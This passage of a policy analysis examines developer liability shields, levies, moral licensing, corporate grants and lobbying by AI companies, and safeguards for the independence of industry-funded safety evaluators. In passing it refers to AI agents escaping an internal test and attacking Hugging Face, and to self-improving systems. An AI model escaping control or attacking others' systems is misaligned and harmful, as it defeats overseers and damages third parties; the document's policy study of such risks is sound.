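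Foskett was passing on anecdotes, and the inspection figures do not show a general loss of vigilance. In the 1990s Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30% to 40% of their tanks a year, although only Illinois kept its fund. But an AI agency could face the same dilemma. It would hesitate to punish a developer if its only means of doing so was to cut off a programme that protected hospitals. Fines or limits on releases would let it punish the developer without hurting the hospitals.

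### Ball's shield for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. A government commission would license several private bodies to write standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. If a customer misused a certified developer's model, the victims could not sue the developer under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

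Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, including a model that escaped from an internal test. The shield therefore would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Ball's case rests partly on how the law treats other basic technologies. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks general-purpose AI will be at least as widely used. If developers were liable for every foreseeable misuse of intelligence, it would be hard to say where that liability ended. Ball also objects to letting judges and juries without technical expertise write the first safety rules. Tort cases are also an expensive way to help victims, since only about half of the money awarded reaches them. But Ball does not want to leave everything to the police and the taxpayer, an arrangement the paper calls "fundamentally unjust". The certification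 standards are meant to make developers pay some of the cost of preventing harm.

Whether the bargain makes developers more careful depends on how much care the certifier requires. Suppose all of the risk in the earlier example comes from misuse by customers. Without a certificate, the developer spends $100 million on care and faces $100 million in expected liability, a total of $200 million. If a certifier requires $150 million of care, the developer gains by joining, and the chance of disaster falls from 1% to about 0.67%. The developer would also join if the certifier required only $20 million, but the chance would then rise to 5%. No developer would join if the certifier required more than $200 million.

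The shield is also worth less if developers rarely lose in court. If victims could win only a quarter of the time, the developer would spend $50 million on care and expect to pay $50 million in liability, so it would reject any standard that cost more than $100 million. Ball's scheme, like Friedman's pool, therefore needs a credible threat of liability to work well.

Once certified, a developer would have little legal reason to do more than the standard required, even if it found a danger that the auditors had missed. The exception for gross negligence would apply only to the worst cases. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so an annual audit could miss a lot. But Ball also expects certification to help developers sell to corporate customers, and fear of losing certification might keep them careful between audits.

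Ball anticipates that developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. But if three of the five leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Foskett's account suggests that officials may hesitate to impose even much narrower penalties.

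One of Ball's variations deals better with catastrophes. The full shield would apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, victims could sue, either without restriction or by overcoming a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the unrestricted version, the developer in the example could still lose its whole $10 billion in a $40 billion disaster.

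A law that sold the same protection for a fixed annual payment would be much worse than Ball's proposal. The developer would pay the same amount however careful it was, and would lose nothing if a customer caused a disaster. If legislators want to offer this protection, they should make developers earn it through verified safety work rather than contributions to a fund.

### When a fine becomes a price

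A charge might also change how people think about the conduct it is meant to discourage. The best-known evidence comes from a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000, *A Fine is a Price*). The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. A parent who came at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels, about $2.70, per child. They removed the fine after twelve weeks.

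| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a fine, they thought they were buying extra childcare. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The parents' contract did not say what would happen if they were late, so they may have worried about something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine suggested that they would face nothing worse than a small bill.

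*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the effect again, using the same fine but a different design, with six fined centres and four without a fine. Late arrivals rose after the fine began and did not fall when it ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. This adds some confidence, but the study is not an independent replication.

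A French town got the opposite result with a different kind of fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine. From January 2013, parents there paid between €1 and €10 for each quarter-hour they were late, depending on their income, and the town could exclude the children of persistent offenders. A working group that included parents had spent a year designing the scheme, and the town explained it as a matter of respect for staff. In the 11 centres with records for both years, late arrivals between January and May fell 42%, from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013, though three of those centres saw an increase. The study had no comparison group and can't separate the effects of the scheme's different parts.

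A levy on all of a developer's revenue is unlikely to work like the Haifa fine, because it does not put a price on any particular act. A closer comparison is a $10 million charge for releasing a model without a required test. A developer that expects to earn $50 million from an early release may skip the test and pay. Unlike most parents, it has lawyers and accountants to work this out in advance, so it would probably be influenced less by any change in its moral outlook than by learning how far it could go. The government could avoid this by making the charge rise with the danger and by keeping the power to stop the release. Asnières combined its fines with a similar threat, which it had never had to carry out.

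### Good deeds and later misconduct

Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for cases where people behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned permission. In a typical experiment, some participants do or recall a good deed while others do something neutral. The researchers then compare how the two groups behave when they can, for example, cheat or give to charity.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 115 such experiments, which had 21,770 participants in total. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. The average effect was 0.26 in published studies and 0.02 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results.

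| Whether anyone observed the participants | Effect before correcting for publication bias | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody did | 0.13 | About zero |
| Someone clearly did | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing depends on reputation, because people who have shown others that they are good can lapse slightly without losing their good name. That could apply to AI companies, which announce their gifts publicly and work under close scrutiny. But the 0.51 is based on only 11 results from 546 people, and its plausible range runs from zero to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also expect only minor lapses, not that people who give to charity will go on to steal cars. Releasing a dangerous model would be a much more serious lapse than those in the experiments.

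Ferguson and colleagues (2024) combined 217 results and found a reliable moral licensing effect only in studies that measured bad behaviour. A rushed release would count as bad behaviour. But the same person makes both choices in the experiments, while in a large company the manager who approves a grant may have no say over a release.

Studies of companies come closer to the question, but they disagree about whether responsible or irresponsible behaviour comes first. In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) predicted that good works would give corporate leaders moral credit that they could use to treat other people less ethically. According to Nealon's account for the University of California, companies that had behaved responsibly were indeed more likely to behave irresponsibly later, especially if the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

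Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested the opposite order, in which companies do good to make up for harm. Using 15 years of data on nearly 3,000 listed companies, they found that those that did more harm also did more good, though the pattern differed between industries.

Both explanations predict that companies that give more will have more misconduct on their record, so this correlation alone cannot show that giving makes a company careless. OpenAI's largest pledge to defenders, for instance, came after the Hugging Face break-in, so it may have been a response to the break-in but could not have caused it. Companies in these studies also choose when and how much to give. A compulsory levy would probably earn a developer less moral credit, because companies get little praise for paying taxes.

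### What would reveal licensing

Researchers could look for licensing by comparing how developers release models before and after they contribute. They could measure, for example, how many days a developer tests a model for safety before release, how many known problems are still open on release day and how many releases it delays for safety. They could also compare these developers with ones that have not contributed, since competition might lead every company to test less in the same year.

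Counting delays would probably not be enough to show whether a levy leads developers to take more risk. Suppose the leading developers release 20 models in the year before a levy begins and delay four of them for safety, then release 20 more the following year and delay two. With six delays among 40 releases, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about a third of the time. Testing time would be more informative because it can be measured for every release. Researchers would need to adjust it for the difficulty of the tests, since better tools might let a developer do the same work in fewer days.

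A developer might make a voluntary gift because it was about to release a risky model or had just had an accident, which could mislead researchers about the gift's effect on risk-taking. A levy that began on a date set by law would be easier to study, especially if the government phased it in, with some developers starting a year before others. Each developer could record its release criteria with an outside evaluator before its first payment, so that any later weakening would be visible.

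Internal records would give the most direct evidence. If executives cited a contribution when they overruled a safety team, or if a developer cut its testing budget soon after gaining a legal shield, investigators could see the connection without waiting for an accident. An evaluator with access to a developer's release meetings could look for such cases in confidence and publish the number found.

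## Whether contributions buy legitimacy

A contribution can also change how people treat the developer that makes it. A company has legitimacy when the public and officials accept its right to keep doing what it does. Frontier developers have reason to want more legitimacy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Those people also elect the legislators who would vote on a levy.

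Contributions could buy developers legitimacy in several ways. Goodwill might lead a regulator or investors to treat a company more leniently after an accident. An organisation that depends on a grant may hesitate to criticise the donor, or may defend it. A donor that pays for research influences which risks researchers study. Legislators may see less need for a compulsory charge if developers already seem to be paying.

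A contribution could benefit a developer most by delaying a charge. A 1% levy on revenue would cost OpenAI about $500 million a year. If a $50 million gift to defenders raised the chance of a one-year delay by ten percentage points, the expected saving would cover the gift. There is no evidence that any developer has made this calculation, but the idea is familiar in economics. *The Value of Corporate Citizenship* (Minor, 2015) cites earlier work which found that companies can face lighter regulation if they act voluntarily first.

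### Research that tobacco companies paid for

In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies ran advertisements in hundreds of newspapers promising to pay for research on tobacco and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, gave grants for more than 40 years, until the 1998 settlement with the states closed it. Outside scientists reviewed the applications, and many grants paid for sound work in fields like genetics and cell biology. Little of this work tested whether cigarettes made people ill, but the companies could point to it as a sign that the question was still open.

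The grants don't seem to have changed the scientists' minds. When K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed researchers the council was funding in 1989, nearly all agreed that smoking was addictive and caused serious disease. The companies gained from the choice of research topics and from their association with respectable science. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades, partly through the council.

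A later attempt met more resistance. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years, nearly $1 billion in total, to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World to support research on ending smoking. The company also sold heated tobacco, so it stood to gain from research that favoured switching to alternatives. The foundation promised to be independent, and its first president, Derek Yach, had worked on tobacco control at the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO, whose approval mattered most, still refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. Philip Morris ended its funding in 2023, and the foundation changed its name the next year.

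Unlike the tobacco companies, several frontier developers have warned publicly that their products could be dangerous. But a donor can steer research without denying a danger. A developer could, for example, pay for many studies of how criminals misuse AI but none of how its own agents escaped from a test.

### Grants and comments to regulators

When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment, and the agency must consider what they write. Officials may trust a charity's comment more than a company's because the charity seems to have nothing to gain. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, tested whether corporate grants undermine that trust. They matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to the largest US companies.

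In the year after a grant, the recipient was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the donor, so a 1% chance in an ordinary year would become 1.76%. The comparison accounts for some companies and charities always caring about the same issues. Their comments were also most similar in the year after a grant. When a recent recipient had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to what the donor had written.

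Some charities may have changed their position for money. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". A grant may also keep a charity quiet. Researchers writing in ProMarket, a website on business and politics, report that Save the Children dropped its support for a soda tax around the time PepsiCo gave it $5 million, though the timing does not prove that the grant was the reason.

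It is also possible that companies gave money to charities that already agreed with them, and the charities could then afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues consider this less worrying but say it can still mislead officials who don't know about the grant. Publishing recipients' names would help with either problem.

An earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimates how much corporate charity is political. It tracks how a company's giving changed when members of Congress moved onto committees that mattered more to the company. When the number of issues shared by the company and a member's committees rose by 10%, the company's foundation gave about 0.4% more to charities in the member's district. Donations from the company's political action committee, which gives to candidates, rose by about 6.4%. Assuming that the campaign donations were entirely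 political, the ratio of the two increases implies that about 6.3% of the charitable giving was political too.

US companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so that share comes to $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what their committees gave to candidates in the 2013–2014 election cycle. Other versions of the calculation give a share of up to 15.9%. Even on the highest estimate, more than four-fifths of corporate giving shows no sign of this motive. But the method detects only gifts aimed at particular legislators, so it would miss a grant meant to steer research or impress the public.

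### Good works and bad news

Two studies of share prices disagree about whether generosity protects a company after something goes wrong. In one, *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) examined 178 events such as lawsuits and regulatory action. Companies known for philanthropy lost less of their value than others. Responsible conduct more closely tied to a company's own business gave no protection.

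Minor found nearly the opposite in a larger dataset of product recalls by large US companies from 1991 to 2012. Companies that had invested in responsible conduct related to the problem avoided losing an average of about $1 billion in value. Those that had given to unrelated causes got no protection, and investors sometimes punished them more.

Minor argues that relevant work protects a company by making negligence seem less likely. Suppose negligence would reduce a company's value by $2 billion. If investors think there is a 60% chance that it was negligent, its value falls by $1.2 billion. If its record of careful testing lowers that estimate to 30%, its value falls by only $600 million. This kind of protection is fairly healthy because the company has to earn it by being careful.

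If the same holds for AI, a developer would get more credit after a break-in for having secured its own systems than for having paid for arts programmes. Grants to curl's maintainers would fall in between, because they concern software security but don't make the developer's own models safer. Neither study examined courts or regulators, so the evidence that gifts reduce official penalties is weaker than the evidence that they influence comments on rules.

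### OpenAI's policy grants

OpenAI has begun to fund organisations that advise governments on AI. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants in August to 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 applications. The company is providing up to $1 million in credits and $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 in cash per project for six months' work.

Nine of the projects are about sharing AI's economic benefits and five are about resilience. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for instance, will design a way for countries to share information on AI and biological risks. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out how companies and governments should respond if an AI system begins to improve itself uncontrollably.

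Tax Foundation's project will assess ways of taxing the AI economy by criteria that include simplicity, stability and the effect on innovation and competitiveness. Its findings could influence whether Congress adopts a levy that OpenAI and other companies would have to pay. But OpenAI also chose to fund Windfall Trust, which has proposed higher taxes on the most profitable companies. A donor trying to suppress the idea of taxing AI would probably have chosen a different group.

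The sums are too small to buy the opinions of an organisation as large as the American Enterprise Institute, another recipient, though they could matter more to a small one that hopes for a second grant. The more plausible concern is that the money influences which subjects get studied. None of the 14 summaries mentions liability for catastrophes or a charge to pay for defences, although Tax Foundation could include such a charge in its study. OpenAI has not published the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether it turned such ideas down or nobody suggested them.

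OpenAI says it wants independent organisations to challenge assumptions, including its own. Their reports, due in 2027, will show whether any of them do.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that developers still spend modest amounts on lobbying. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter. Meta, which did not donate to the Linux Foundation's grants for maintainers, spent $5.9 million that quarter, according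 to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Much more money has gone into elections, largely through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Leading the Future, which favours lighter AI regulation, raised $50.3 million between mid-August and the end of December 2025, according to its filing with the US election regulator, the FEC (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the group's largest donors up to March 2026: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman ($12.5 million each). OpenAI itself is not among the top donors listed.

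Anthropic, by contrast, has twice donated company money to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

| Spending | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for defence programmes, 2026 | $4 million to $14 million | Up to $10 million |
| Credits and subsidised access promised, 2026 | Up to $135 million | About $1 billion |
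| Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | About $3.5 million | About $2.2 million |
| Large campaign donations | $40 million | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman personally |

Anthropic therefore gave at least 2.8 times as much cash to campaigners as to these defence programmes. If defenders used all of Anthropic's credits, and each dollar of credit cost Anthropic 56 cents, the credits would cost about $76 million, nearly twice its campaign donations. The OpenAI Foundation's planned $130 million in resilience grants would also far exceed the Brockmans' donations, though the foundation is separate from the company.

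AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center. That is about 11 times the $16.5 million in cash that companies promised defenders that year. The comparison is rough because the political total includes investors who don't build models, but it suggests that the industry has money for causes it considers urgent.

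These figures don't show how much of the money went towards fighting a levy. Lobbyists must disclose the subjects they discuss but not which side they take. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on in the second quarter.

Critics are divided over what the companies want. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million shows this is an exaggeration, but supporting regulation can also serve a company's interests. According to Earle, James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from rules that hinder its competitors. A levy with a large fixed fee could hinder competitors, while one that exempted small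 companies would be less useful for keeping rivals out.

### Real help from a mixed motive

Repairing a software flaw protects a hospital whether the donor who paid for the repair wanted to help, to look good or to win customers. Donors who care about their reputation may also be more reliable, because journalists can check whether they keep their public promises. If critics dismiss every gift as a bribe, companies will have less reason to give.

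Developers also have a practical reason to pay for safer open-source software, because they use it themselves. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) describes an April 2026 attack on a programming tool called Axios (unrelated to the news outlet). The attack affected a system at OpenAI and could have let the attackers misuse the certificate that shows a Mac program comes from OpenAI. Funding the people who maintain such tools protects the company as well as everyone else.

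The same article calls the grants to maintainers "a genuine start" but warns developers not to use the flaws they find as leverage to win business contracts. A company that reports serious weaknesses in software that banks rely on gives those banks a reason to buy its security products. The article doesn't accuse any developer of using flaws this way, and the reports could be useful even if one did. But a developer seeking sales may report large numbers of flaws to impress customers, when maintainers need fewer reports and more repairs. The Atlantic Council therefore wants developers to prioritize flaws that attackers are already using.

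A gift can also do good and still leave defenders worse off. Suppose a $50 million gift pays for $50 million of useful repairs but persuades Congress to delay by a year a levy that would have raised $119 million for the same work. Defenders would lose $69 million. If Congress would not have passed the levy even without the gift, they would gain the full $50 million. How a gift affects the chance of a levy may therefore matter more than the donor's motives.

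### Five tests of a gift

Outsiders can't observe a donor's motives, but they can look for signs of them in how a programme works. A gift meant mainly to help should pay for something that would not have happened otherwise, and come in a form that recipients can use. Someone other than the donor should choose the recipients, who should be free to criticise the donor. The donor should not be opposing a compulsory charge that would serve the same purpose. Honest donors may fail some of these tests, for instance because they oppose a levy on principle, so a single failure proves little.

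| Test | Linux Foundation grants, March 2026 | OpenAI's policy grants, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | Unclear, since some donors already supported the same work | Unclear |
| Cash or credits | All cash | Cash and credits, in roughly equal amounts |
| Who chooses recipients | Security initiatives, one of which donors help to run | OpenAI |
| Freedom to criticise | A senior maintainer said at the launch that grants would not be enough | OpenAI invites challenge, but no reports are out yet |
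| Position on a levy | Seven donors with no joint position | OpenAI's announcement takes none |

The Linux Foundation grants do better, mainly because they are in cash and the donors have less control. Some evidence also suggests that people who receive help from AI developers feel able to speak frankly about it. Daniel Stenberg accepted free scans of curl from Anthropic and then published how few of the reported vulnerabilities were real. But well-known maintainers like Stenberg can be frank at little risk, and a small project that needs its grant renewed may be more cautious.

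Little public evidence shows whether these contributions pay for work that would not have happened otherwise. Google and Microsoft have supported Alpha-Omega, one of the initiatives that manage the Linux Foundation money, since 2022, so part of the $12.5 million may have replaced grants they would have made anyway. OpenAI has not said which of its 14 projects would have gone ahead without its money, or how much each will receive. Neither programme has published its grant contracts, which would show whether a donor can review findings before publication or stop paying a recipient that criticises it.

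A developer can support AI regulation without supporting a levy for defence. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it, but he was responding to job losses. A developer would show clearer support for a defence levy by giving defenders money now and asking Congress to require it and its competitors to keep paying.

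OpenAI could help researchers test for additionality and influence by naming the applicants it nearly chose. Researchers could check how many of these runners-up carried out their projects anyway, and whether they criticised OpenAI more often than the winners did. With only 14 winners, the results would be suggestive at best. Even if seven of 14 runners-up criticised the company and only two of the winners did, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

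A larger study could follow all the organisations that AI companies fund and check whether their comments to regulators change after each grant, as Bertrand and colleagues did for grants from corporate foundations. They relied on the foundations' tax returns, which list every recipient. Those returns don't include gifts that come directly from a company, including credits, so developers would have to publish the recipients, amounts and dates themselves.

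## How industry-funded safety bodies stay independent

A safety evaluator's job is to find fault with developers, who may be paying for it. If it keeps quiet about them, it can't do that job, whereas a charity that keeps quiet about a donor can still do most of its work. Several industries have faced this problem for decades, and their mistakes are a useful guide to how an AI levy or pool should pay its inspectors.

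### What sponsorship does to findings

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable findings on side effects was 1.37, but the plausible range was 0.64 to 2.93, so that effect is unknown.

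Sponsored studies did at least as well as others on the standard checks of quality. Bias therefore probably enters through choices that those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose, and which results to publish. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Manufacturers sponsored most of the trials, and the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of those.

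The Cochrane review can't prove that industry funding caused the difference, since companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work. It also can't identify which studies are wrong, and it has no data on AI. But AI evaluators make similar choices, including which abilities to test, how many attempts to give the model and whether to switch off its safeguards. A developer that influences those choices can sway an evaluation's conclusions without altering any test results.

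### Carmakers and their regulator share the bill

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied the effects of vehicle exhaust since 1980. The motor industry and the EPA each provide half of its core budget. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second, which has no part in choosing them, reviews each finished report and publishes a commentary with it. The institute publishes its results regardless of which funder they suit.

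In the late 1990s, industry groups attacked two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, because the EPA had relied on them to justify stricter limits. The institute, partly funded by carmakers, commissioned a new team to reanalyse the original data. In 2000 the team confirmed the link, which weakened the carmakers' case.

The institute's independent reviewers have also missed a serious error. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated the results of a large study the institute had funded. Correcting it lowered the estimated rise in deaths for a given increase in particles from 0.41% to 0.27%. The institute published corrected analyses the next year. The error had favoured stricter regulation, so it is not evidence that carmakers controlled the work.

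### Inspectors from other power plants

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and pay for it through membership dues. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect and rate each plant about every two years. INPO tells chief executives the ratings in front of their peers. A poor rating can also raise the premium a plant pays to the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plant itself and is separate from the Price-Anderson pool.

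An operator therefore loses money and standing if its plant does badly. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had found it.

Outsiders can't easily judge how often INPO misses such things, because it keeps its ratings and plant reports confidential. A campaign group sued for INPO reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held, and lost on appeal in 1992. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also keeps people who live nearby from knowing whether an inspection was lenient or strict.

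### A fee that the auditors can't withhold

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely policed themselves. A Public Oversight Board supervised them, but the profession funded it. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of whether firms were obeying independence rules, the accountants' professional body said it would not pay for them.

In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Listed companies and brokers must pay its main fee, and the companies' share is divided in proportion to their market value. An audit firm that dislikes an inspection therefore can't cut off this funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the PCAOB's five board members and approves its budget.

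The PCAOB's weak point was that its staff could leave for jobs at the firms they inspected. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some of the lists came from an employee who was still at the board and hoped to join KPMG. The firm could then fix problems in those audits before the inspections. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty over the leaks and cheating by employees in training exams.

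A compulsory fee also doesn't protect a body from the government. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, and the next chair resigned in 2025 at the SEC chairman's request.

### From gambling donations to a levy

British gambling companies used to choose how much to give for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Their licences required a contribution but set no minimum, and some companies gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that distributed it. In 2022 NHS England announced that its gambling clinics would stop taking the industry's money, partly because patients were uncomfortable using a service that gambling companies paid for.

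In April 2025 the British government replaced gambling operators' voluntary donations with a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. An online casino that keeps £500 million a year owes £5.5 million. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, and public bodies decide who receives it.

Under the levy, companies no longer choose how much they pay or who receives it, but the budget still rises and falls with how much people lose. A very successful prevention campaign would therefore reduce its own funding. An AI levy set at a fixed share of revenue would have the same flaw.

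### Six safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Where its value showed |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fee set by a formula | A payer refusing to fund an unwelcome review | Accountants in 2000 |
| Several payers with different interests | One payer's preferences deciding the work | Carmakers and the EPA |
| Allocation by people the payers don't appoint | Money going only to harmless questions | British gambling |
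| A right to publish | A payer burying a bad result | The 2000 study of particles |
| Multi-year money | An evaluator softening a report before its funding comes up for renewal | Credits and grants that expire within months |
| Limits on moving between payer and body | Inspectors pleasing or informing a future employer | KPMG |

Having several funders helps a safety body stay independent only if they want different things. Six AI developers might all prefer lenient tests, in which case funding from all six would be little better than funding from one. The Health Effects Institute works partly because its two funders often disagree.

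Staggered multi-year grants are easy to arrange and reduce donors' leverage over an evaluator. If an evaluator spends $12 million a year and every grant lasts one year, its donors can threaten to withhold the full $12 million every year. With three-year grants, a third of which end each year, donors can withhold only $4 million in the first year, and the evaluator has time to replace it.

Limits on staff moving between developers and safety bodies are the hardest rules to apply to AI, because few people outside the developers understand frontier models. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded the non-profit evaluator METR. A permanent ban on such moves would exclude many of the best evaluators. A milder rule could follow US federal banking law, which requires senior examiners who leave the government to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

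### The companies' fund and their invited evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' own association, has an AI Safety Fund that pays outside researchers for work such as testing models. The fund started in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the grants until the forum took over in 2025. The fund has several contributors, some of which are not AI companies, but contributions are voluntary and the forum answers to the companies whose models the researchers study. The most useful change, at no cost to the developers, would be to have a board they don't appoint choose the grants.

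Access matters as much as money, because outsiders can't inspect a private model without the developer's permission. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

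The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose which agency examines it or ask the examiners to leave, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. METR's funding does give it some protection. As of 2025, it said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some had given it free access and credits. An evaluator funded by donations can still pay its staff if a developer stops working with it, but it would have much less to report on.

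In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors makes it harder to conceal a problem that more than one of them has found. The agreed scopes deserve the closest attention because the medical evidence suggests that bias often enters through the choice of research question.

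Delaying a warning can matter almost as much as vetoing it. Open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones by Raschka's measure, so a warning published three months late might describe a danger already present in models anyone can download. Contracts should set a maximum delay, and the evaluator should be able to tell the government at once.

A very small levy could pay for evaluators to work inside AI developers. Six evaluators at each of five developers, at $500,000 a year each including computing, would cost $15 million a year. That is about 0.013% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue at recent rates. If the levy paid for the evaluators, no developer could choose or dismiss its own.

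### When the developer hires its own verifier

Outside inspection is becoming more common, but developers mostly choose their own inspectors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

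The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a stricter proposal introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, probably about five companies. The verifier would judge whether a developer was controlling catastrophic risks well enough, including those from models it used only internally.

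The bill contains several of the safeguards. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and require verifiers to disclose their funding. A verifier would lose its licence if a change in its circumstances compromised its independence. Verifiers would send reports at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy first.

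The developer would publish the report within 30 days, with redactions to protect things like trade secrets, security and privacy. The developer would have to explain the redactions, and officials who thought one was too broad could ask the department to review it. GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

These are good rules, but the developer would still choose the verifier, and the bill doesn't require it to keep the same one for any set period. For the separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. This prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but it could still hire a different auditor the next year.

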